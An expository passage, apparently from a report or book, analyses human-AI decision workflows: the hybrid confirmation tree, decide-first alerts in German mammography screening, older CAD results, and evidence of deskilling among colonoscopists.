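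An employer could also interview a candidate only if both the human and AI judgments are positive, or if either one is. These rules mostly trade one kind of mistake for another. If half the candidates are good and errors are independent, each rule is right 80% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, bring in a second person instead. They call their procedure the *hybrid confirmation tree*:

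1. A person and the AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that answer is final.

The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person works only on disputed cases. At least one person always approves the final answer, which matters where the law requires someone to be accountable for it.

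### Ten old datasets

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people from earlier experiments. For each case, they applied the tree to the AI's answer and the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case without advice. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice.

| Task | AI's accuracy | Tree's advantage over advice, in points (95% range) | Cases needing a second person |
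|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 87% | 6.7 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 67% | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 83% | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 109 clinicians | 80% | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| Judging news headlines | 52% | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
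| Book reviews, positive or negative | 84% | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, less experienced doctors | 79% | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |
| Beer reviews, positive or negative | 84% | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% |

The tree did better on all ten tasks, although the ranges for four of them include zero. Berger and colleagues report an overall advantage of 4.45 points. That figure is heavily influenced by the rearrest predictions, which make up 1,983 of the 3,220 cases. The simple average across the ten tasks is 3.4 points.

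For rearrest, deepfakes and the smaller skin cancer study, people gave a first answer just before they saw the advice, as in an ordinary decide-first workflow. The tree beat that workflow by 4.6 to 5.8 points, compared with an average advantage of 2.7 points on the other seven tasks. Three tasks are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the evidence that people cling to an answer they have just recorded.

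### When people are close to guessing

Four of the datasets also included people who saw an explanation from the AI, in 16 versions altogether. Berger and colleagues count the tree as better in 11 of these comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three.

The 11 wins are less impressive than they sound. In three, people saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's answer. In seven others, the range of plausible differences includes zero. The clearest win over an AI that gave both an answer and an explanation was in the larger skin cancer study, where the tree was about three points more accurate.

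All three losses were on hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. A tiebreaker who is nearly guessing rejects about half of the AI's good corrections. If errors were independent, a tree with these people and an 87% accurate AI would be right about 69% of the time.

The tree's largest loss, by 6.0 points, was to people who saw the AI's answer together with its accuracy. The tree had won by 6.7 points in the main comparison on the same task. So telling people how accurate the AI was seems to have helped them more than removing its advice would have.

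### Telling good advice from bad

Berger and colleagues explain the tree's advantage with *signal detection theory*, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart, in this case good and bad advice, from how readily she says yes. They conclude that people who receive advice fail to see which of it is good and are also too reluctant to take any.

People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The table shows how often the advised person, or the tiebreaker in the tree, ended up with the AI's answer.

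| | Advised person | Tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 20% | 53% |

Advised people accepted only a third of the corrections they needed, but the tiebreakers were hardly better at telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones. On the theory's usual scale, where zero means no ability to tell them apart, the averages work out to about 0.43 for advised people and 0.48 for tiebreakers. The main difference was that tiebreakers sided with the AI far more often, which helped because the AI was right in most disagreements.

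The same figures suggest that always following the AI would have worked about as well as the tree, without a second person. The person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in about 21 of those. The tree also settled about 21 correctly, compared with 17 or 18 for advised people. These are averages over very different tasks, and the tiebreaker would help more on tasks where the AI is weak.

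The tree is also worse at catching the AI's errors, which is the usual reason for keeping a person involved. On cases the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advised people and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. A tiebreaker often makes the same mistake as the AI, whereas an advised person who was initially right usually keeps her answer.

The best remedy depends on the task. On hotel reviews, people could have matched the tree just by accepting more advice. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time alone and the AI 84%, so they would have had to become much better at judging when to accept the AI's advice. The theory matched the actual winner in 37 of 41 comparisons. But it used accuracy and acceptance rates from the same data, so this result shows that the theory fits those experiments but doesn't show that it can forecast new ones.

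### A worked example

Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. If all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and the third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the tiebreaker are right.

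If recruiters are right 75% of the time and an AI is right 85% of the time, the first recruiter and the AI will both be right on about 64 of 100 résumés and both wrong on about 4. They will disagree on the other 32 or 33, and the second recruiter will decide three-quarters of those correctly, so the tree is right 88.1% of the time, about three points more than the AI alone.

This advantage disappears if the AI is good enough. Two recruiters who agree can outvote the AI, and with h = 0.75 they should do so only if the AI's accuracy is below 90%. With a 95% accurate AI, the tree is right about 92% of the time, which is worse than using the AI alone.

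Errors are rarely independent, because some cases mislead everyone. A candidate with an engineering degree who is poor at mathematics may fool the recruiters as well as the AI. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much more often two judges agree than they would by chance, on a scale from 0 (no extra agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula that accounts for this agreement, and the table applies it to the same recruiters and AI.

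| Kappa, first recruiter and AI | Kappa, two recruiters | Tree's accuracy | Readings per 100 résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.1% | 133 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 86.5% | 126 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 84.2% | 133 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 83.1% | 126 |

A modest correlation is enough to lower the tree's accuracy below the AI's 85%. The correlation between the two recruiters accounts for more of the drop here. When the first recruiter is wrong and the AI is right, an independent second recruiter makes the same mistake 25% of the time, but with a kappa of 0.3 between the recruiters, this rises to 47.5%.

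Real data look more like the bottom row than the top one. *The hybrid confirmation tree* tested the procedure on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and world events. On all six, the tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, but less accurate than the machine alone. In five datasets, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the machine's. An employer should therefore choose a tiebreaker who is likely to make different mistakes from the first person, perhaps someone with different training.

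### What the second person costs

The tree needs 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a three-person vote. But most employers would be switching to it from a single person advised by an AI, and for them the tree adds work. At five minutes per résumé, one recruiter takes 8 hours and 20 minutes to read 100 résumés, while the tree takes about 11 hours when errors are independent.

If the invented recruiters accepted advice at the average rates from the ten datasets, the advised recruiter would be right about 80% of the time and the tree about 84%. The tree would make four more correct decisions but need 32 or 33 extra readings, or about 40 minutes of work for each additional correct decision. The AI alone would be right 85% of the time with no human work, so the tree makes most sense where a person has to approve every decision.

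The tree's benefit also depends on the tiebreaker's accuracy. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without advice. When the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third, the least accurate third did 17 points better with the tree than with advice, and the most accurate third did 5.6 points better. When the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third, every group did slightly worse than with advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the first judgment and bring in senior doctors only for disagreements, which are a minority of cases.

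### Is the person's answer worth collecting?

An employer doesn't need a human answer on every case if it can tell in advance which answers will matter. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best possible formula for combining people's answers with the AI's ratings would have been only 0.4 points more accurate than the best version of selective automation, which needed human answers only on the uncertain statements.

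This is because the formula would have done nearly the same thing. A person's answer was almost never strong enough evidence to overturn the AI's answer when the AI was confident, and when it was unsure, the formula could do no better than the person already did.

People in this experiment saw the AI's rating before they answered, so their answers were not independent. This probably matters little, since the formula also used the rating and people's reduced effort lowered accuracy very little. The formula used only one person's answer. Unaided fact-checkers were right 68.9% of the time and the AI 73.3%, so a majority vote of two people and the AI would be right about 79% of the time if all errors were independent, or about 76% with a kappa of 0.3 between the two people. The vote would take about 68 seconds of human work per statement, compared with 20 for selective automation.

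A better AI removes even this possible gain. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 86.4% of statements, but a tree using it and the same people would reach only about 84.5%, even if their errors were fully independent.

Another reason for caution about formulas that use people's stated probabilities, according to Agarwal and colleagues, is that people may report them strategically. A recruiter who is 70% sure about a candidate, and expects the formula to discount her opinion, might enter 95%. The tree is less vulnerable to this because it accepts only yes or no.

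### Would people still try?

Hiding the AI's answer prevents the recruiter from copying it, but she still knows that it will be combined with hers. As in the model by Athey and colleagues, expecting a backstop can reduce her effort, even if she never sees the AI's answer.

The ten datasets provide little evidence about this. In most of them, the unaided judgments came from a group without AI advice or from an earlier session, so people had no reason to think that an AI would help settle the case. The rearrest, deepfake and smaller skin cancer studies come closer, because people gave their first answers just before receiving advice. But they could still revise those answers, and nobody had told them that an AI and a second person might outvote them.

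The first recruiter could have less incentive to work hard, because her answer affects the outcome only if the AI and the second recruiter would disagree. In the independent example, that happens in 32.5% of cases, so if she becomes 10 points more accurate, the team gains only about 3 points. The second recruiter, who breaks ties, has more reason to work hard, since his answer is always final and he knows that the case is disputed.

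If the first recruiter guesses, the tree's accuracy falls from 88% to 80%, and the second recruiter has to read half of the résumés. A careless first answer does more harm here than in an ordinary decide-first workflow, where the first recruiter can still correct it after seeing the advice. She might also ask a chatbot that makes the same mistakes as the employer's AI. She and the employer's AI would then agree on wrong answers, and the second recruiter would not see those cases.

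Weakening the AI would do little to restore her effort. If the AI were right 75% of the time instead of 85%, her answer would matter in 37.5% of cases instead of 32.5%. The tree's accuracy would fall to 84.4%, and both recruiters would have to be right 80% of the time instead of 75% to make up the difference. A bonus for correct first answers would give her a much stronger reason to read the résumé.

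Before adopting the tree, an employer could test whether staff try less hard when they know an AI will also vote. It would have staff judge past cases with known outcomes, tell a random half of the staff about the AI's vote, and compare the accuracy of the two groups.

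## Screening programmes and the upkeep of skill over time

Most experiments on the timing of advice last an hour or two, but an employer needs to know how people work with an AI after a year. Cancer screening gives some evidence on longer use, because doctors have worked with detection software on hundreds of thousands of patients.

### The second-reader rule

American radiologists worked under a decide-first rule long before anyone applied the term "cognitive forcing" to AI advice. *Computer-aided detection* (CAD) is an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret the images before they see the marks. They may then add findings, but they may not drop one of their own because the software failed to mark it, so the software acts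 as a second reader.

Under this rule, the marks can only increase the number of women a radiologist recalls for further tests. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* also describes an early study by Freer and Ulissey, in which radiologists found 19.5% more cancers after they started using CAD. Recalls rose by nearly as much, from 6.5% of women to 7.7%. The radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) tested 19 radiologists on 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancers were found only after a negative screening. With CAD, the radiologists recalled 42% of the women with cancer instead of 32%, but also 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. Their ability to tell the two groups apart, measured on a scale from signal detection theory, barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.51, so the CAD marks mostly made them more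 willing to recall women.

Results in routine use were even more disappointing. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman, Buist et al., 2015) compared 495,818 American mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*, radiologists with CAD were no better at finding cancers or at clearing healthy women. They did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that may never become dangerous. Kaiser Permanente Washington's press release on the study, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), says that no subgroup of women benefited and warns that CAD may miss cancers.

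The review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites a study in which radiologists took 19% longer with CAD and recalled 11% more women. Even so, about nine in ten American practices with digital mammography used CAD between 2008 and 2016.

Lehman and colleagues compared CAD with no CAD, so their study doesn't test whether radiologists should see the marks before or after their own reading. The number of false marks probably explains the poor results better than the order does. In the 2003 test, the software made 2.8 marks per case and marked 82% of the healthy women's mammograms. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,800 marks, although only about six of the women would have cancer. A radiologist is sensible to dismiss nearly every mark, but she can easily dismiss the few that point to cancer as well.

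### An alert only after a disagreement

Newer software can interrupt radiologists much less often. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a system called Vara MG at 12 sites of the German breast screening programme. Their study, PRAIM, ran from July 2021 to February 2023 and covered 119 radiologists and 463,094 women, 461,818 of whom were included in the analysis. Two radiologists in the programme read each examination independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference.

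The system combines an advice-first and a decide-first workflow. It tags about 57% of examinations as "normal", and radiologists see this tag in their worklist before they open the images. For the 1.5% of examinations that the AI scores as most suspicious, the radiologist first reads the images without help. An alert appears only if she calls the examination normal. It marks the suspicious area, and she must accept or reject the suggestion. The remaining examinations have no tag or alert.

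Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software or their usual viewer for each examination. The AI group included the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software. The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
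| Women recalled per 1,000, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, raw | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with the AI (the data are compatible with an increase of 6% to 31%) and recalled about as many women. Before adjustment, the increase in cancers found was smaller, and the AI group had 16% more recalls.

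Eisemann and colleagues had good reason to adjust their analysis, because some radiologists used the AI software to read all the examinations it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. This left more of the cancers in the control group. When the researchers learned of this, they changed their analysis plan to weight the data so that both groups had the same mix of radiologists and the same share of normal tags, giving most weight to pairs of radiologists who used both viewers often.

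The result held after further adjustment for age, breast density and screening round. A check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no effect, as it should, but its margin of error was about 10 points either way, so a bias half the size of the main result could have gone unnoticed. In the published counts, 3.7% of examinations without a normal tag in the AI group were suspicious enough for an alert, compared with 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may have had slightly more cancer to find, unless the weighting by radiologist removed that difference too. Some of the study's authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

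MASAI, a randomised trial that Eisemann and colleagues cite, supports a gain of about this size from AI in screening, but it did not test this kind of alert. Instead, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read an examination. Detection rose by 20% (range 0% to 50%), and recalls rose from 2.0% to 2.2% of women.

In PRAIM, screening with AI found one extra cancer per 1,000 women. DCIS accounted for 0.6 per 1,000, and the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, because some of the extra DCIS would never have harmed anyone. If the AI is finding dangerous cancers early, fewer should appear between screening rounds. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check this after two to three years.

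### What came of the alerts

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough for an alert. The radiologist had already flagged 1,726 of them, so the alert appeared in the other 2,233, or about one in every 117 examinations in the group. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. One alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and 38% of the women recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalled women in the group.

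Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise", but some may have been found without the alert. A second radiologist also read each examination, and her suspicion alone would have been enough for a consensus conference.

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. Rejecting an alert is the right response when the woman doesn't have cancer, so the rejections don't show that radiologists were careless. Only the later follow-up can show how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer.

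The decide-first step added little time, since radiologists have to read the images anyway. The median reading took 16 seconds with a normal tag, 30 seconds with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for the most suspicious group. If each alert added about 70 seconds, radiologists spent roughly 13 minutes on alerts for each cancer that followed. This is probably an overestimate, because suspicious images take longer to read even without an alert. A 30-second delay like the one in the meal experiment, applied to every examination in the AI group, would have added about 2,200 hours.

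### How radiologists got around the software

Radiologists could see an alert only after giving their own answer, but they could avoid alerts altogether by using the other viewer. Those who switched to it after the normal examinations kept the system's time savings while avoiding alerts that could challenge their judgment. In the control group, 3,140 examinations were suspicious enough for an alert, but the radiologists could not receive one.

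The radiologists switched for practical reasons. The AI software lacked a zoom function that they used for difficult images, and its annotations didn't display properly in a conference with colleagues who used another viewer. Employees may therefore avoid a forcing design for reasons other than disliking it.

The normal tags may have made some radiologists less watchful. Among examinations tagged normal, radiologists found cancer in 20 of 154,891 in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 of 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 20, and some radiologists in the control group had also seen the tag before switching. Radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women with normal tags, so they can't simply have stopped looking.

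Either way, few cancers were affected. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations with a normal tag, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read. As in the fact-checking experiment, selective automation did well on the cases where the AI was confident. The alert would remain useful after such a change because it concerns only the examinations that people would still read.

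### Habituation

People get used to interruptions, so a forcing design that works in the first week may not work in the tenth. PRAIM comes closest to showing that a prompt given once the person has made their own judgment still has an effect after weeks of use. Across nearly 20 months, radiologists accepted almost half the alerts, so they were evidently still reading them. But the study gives only totals for the whole period, so a steady decline would not be visible. Eisemann and colleagues describe the period as a learning phase and expect that radiologists' behaviour may change with familiarity.

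Radiologists will probably keep heeding the alerts for longer than they heeded CAD marks. Alerts appear in fewer than one in a hundred examinations, and radiologists find cancer after one alert in 11, so they have little reason to start dismissing them unread. The recruiter experiment is less encouraging, because the extra time that people spent with the weaker AI shrank within a single session.

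PRAIM also doesn't show how carefully radiologists looked before the alert. A radiologist who knows that an alert will catch her worst mistakes might read faster, but the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so they can't tell whether this happened. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which doctors detected significantly less when they expected AI support. This is effort crowd-out, where people put in less effort because they expect help, and the model by Athey and colleagues predicts it for a decide-first workflow.

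The software's records could settle much of this. They would show what share of the most suspicious examinations each radiologist flagged before any alert, and how that share changed over months of use. A falling share would mean that the radiologist had begun to rely on the alert.

### Unaided detection in colonoscopy

Reading less carefully with an AI is a smaller problem if people can still do the job without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied whether doctors keep that ability in colonoscopy, an inspection of the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn into cancer.

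In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on live colonoscopy video, and used it on some days but not others. Researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

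Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall in Norway. Their 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so only the direction of change can be compared between the two countries.

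| | Before AI | AI on | AI off on some days | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors improved while they had the AI. After losing it, neither they nor the experienced Norwegian doctors were reliably better or worse than before they had it. Before adjustment for differences between patients, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp had changed by somewhere between a 24% fall and a 12% rise, whereas the Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma fell by 30%.

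Lost skill is probably not the whole explanation for the decline in the Polish data. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier, so something may have lowered detection whether or not they used AI. The national screening programme stopped at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that this increase in workload could account for the decline.

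The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as would be expected if those rates had been high by chance in the three months beforehand. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

If the doctors did get worse, comparing AI days with AI-free days would make the AI look better than it is. Detection was about 3 points higher on AI days than on AI-free days, but it had been 3 points higher still before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this effect has inflated the benefits reported in some randomised trials. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives a simple example. If performance with an AI falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70, the AI's apparent benefit rises from 10 to 15. A trial of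 a decide-first workflow could have the same problem, so it should measure unaided performance before anyone receives the AI.

### Lost skill or lost effort

Heydari distinguishes between losing a skill through lack of practice and keeping the skill but no longer using it because checking a reliable AI is seldom worth the effort. Rewarding people for checking can restore their effort, but a lost skill needs practice or retraining.

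Habit is a more plausible explanation for the Polish result than forgetting or effort crowd-out. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a box on the screen may scan the bowel less actively even when no box will come. Both research teams mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. Three months seems too short for a doctor with 27 years' experience to forget how to find an adenoma. The calculation that explains effort crowd-out doesn't fit either, because on an AI-free day the doctor could see that the AI was off and that nothing would catch what she missed, so she had good reason to look carefully.

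Pedersen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the difference between the two countries. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and a bad habit may fade once the AI is gone. This would reassure a hospital that loses its AI for a month, but not one that uses AI on most patients and expects its doctors to notice what the AI misses.

The Norwegian study has its own weaknesses. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. These doctors also reached that phase about 17 months after the first, and they would normally have improved in that time. That they were no worse than at the start doesn't show that they learned as much as they would have without the AI. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which unaided detection held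 steady after AI was introduced.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, which appeared before the Norwegian results, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested a forcing design, although Budzyń and colleagues say others should examine cognitive forcing as a remedy. The doctors in their Polish study performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, so if AI caused the decline, the simpler remedy of regular unaided practice was not enough to prevent it.

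### Learning from one's own attempts

People who are still learning may never acquire the skill. Heydari describes a field experiment by Bastani and others in which students worked with GPT-4. Those with the ordinary chat interface did better while they had it, but worse than a control group once they lost it. Students who used a tutoring version of the same model, with guidance informed by teachers, largely avoided this loss. The way students received help therefore mattered a great deal. But the tutor differed from the ordinary interface in more than one way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attempting an answer first.

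Heydari also models how a person's own attempts could build the knowledge that an AI lacks. The model has 25 equally common types of case. The AI always solves 20 of them and never solves the other five, its *blind spots*. The person starts out knowing 10 of the 20 types the AI solves and one of its blind spots.

In the AI-led workflow, she uses the AI's answer and can learn only the types that the AI solves. In the independent workflow, she attempts every case herself before combining her answer with the AI's, and corrective feedback allows her to learn the blind spots too. Each time she meets a type she doesn't know and has a chance to learn it, she succeeds half the time. The attempt costs effort worth 0.06 of a correct answer. If she knows m blind spots, the expected value of a case is

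0.8 in the AI-led workflow and 0.8 + m/25 − 0.06 in the independent one.

When she knows one blind spot, her own attempt is worth 0.78, less than the 0.80 she gets by following the AI. She has to know at least two before an attempt is worthwhile, but she can learn the second only by making attempts that aren't yet worthwhile. The table shows Heydari's simulated results after 30 cases, which follow from the model's assumptions and don't describe real people.

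| First 30 cases | Accuracy without AI | Blind spots known, on average | Next case, AI-led | Next case, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led | 62.2% | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Independent | 69.5% | 2.8 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

An overall test of skill can miss this difference. Heydari also stops the simulation when the person knows 17 of the 25 types, so the person's unaided accuracy is 68% in either workflow. After AI-led work, 16 of these are types the AI could have solved anyway, and the person should keep following it. After independent work, the person knows 2.7 of the AI's blind spots on average, and their own attempts are worth making. An employer who wants to know whether staff can still correct an AI should therefore test them on cases the AI gets wrong.

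The benefit of working independently takes time to appear. Over 14 cases, the AI-led workflow gives the higher total, if knowledge left at the end is given no value. Over 60 cases, independent work is ahead by about 4%. This advantage is also specific to a particular AI, and it disappears if a new version is equally accurate but four of its five blind spots are in new places. The German radiologists received three updates to their AI models in under 20 months.

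If people who follow the AI learn about its blind spots as quickly as the other group, both groups end up with the same knowledge. Heydari tried 135 combinations of effort cost and learning rates, and the best next workflow depended on the earlier one in 23 of them. The model also leaves out forgetting, so it covers how people build skill but not how experienced doctors might lose it.

The independent workflow would score about 0.85 after 30 cases if the team always kept the right answer when either the person or the AI had it. That is the most generous assumption, and people are far worse at this. If they sided with the AI in disagreements as rarely as the advised people in Berger and colleagues' datasets (34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong), the workflow would score about 0.69, well below the 0.80 from following the AI. These rates imply that people would lose about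 18% of the AI's correct answers, while Heydari tested only losses of up to 5%. Asking people to attempt each case may therefore teach them a lot but still lower accuracy, unless the employer keeps their attempts separate from the final decision.

### A weaker AI in the same model

Heydari doesn't consider a deliberately weaker AI, but one is easy to add. Suppose the AI loses five of its 20 types at random and solves only 15. The person already knows half of those five on average, so she now knows about 3.5 of the AI's ten blind spots, and attempting cases herself is worthwhile from the first day. With perfect combination, the team's first case is worth 0.68. After 30 cases, its next case is worth about 0.80, which the stronger AI alone would have delivered at the start.

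With the stronger AI and a rule that she must attempt every case first, the first case is worth 0.78, rising to 0.85 after 30 cases. She learns exactly as much as she would with the weaker AI, because she attempts the same cases. The rule is better than the weaker AI throughout, as long as she makes a real attempt. If she enters token first answers, she learns no more than in the AI-led workflow and never discovers what the AI gets wrong. With the weaker AI she has a reason to try from the start, whereas under the rule the employer has to give her one until she knows enough for her attempts to be worthwhile.
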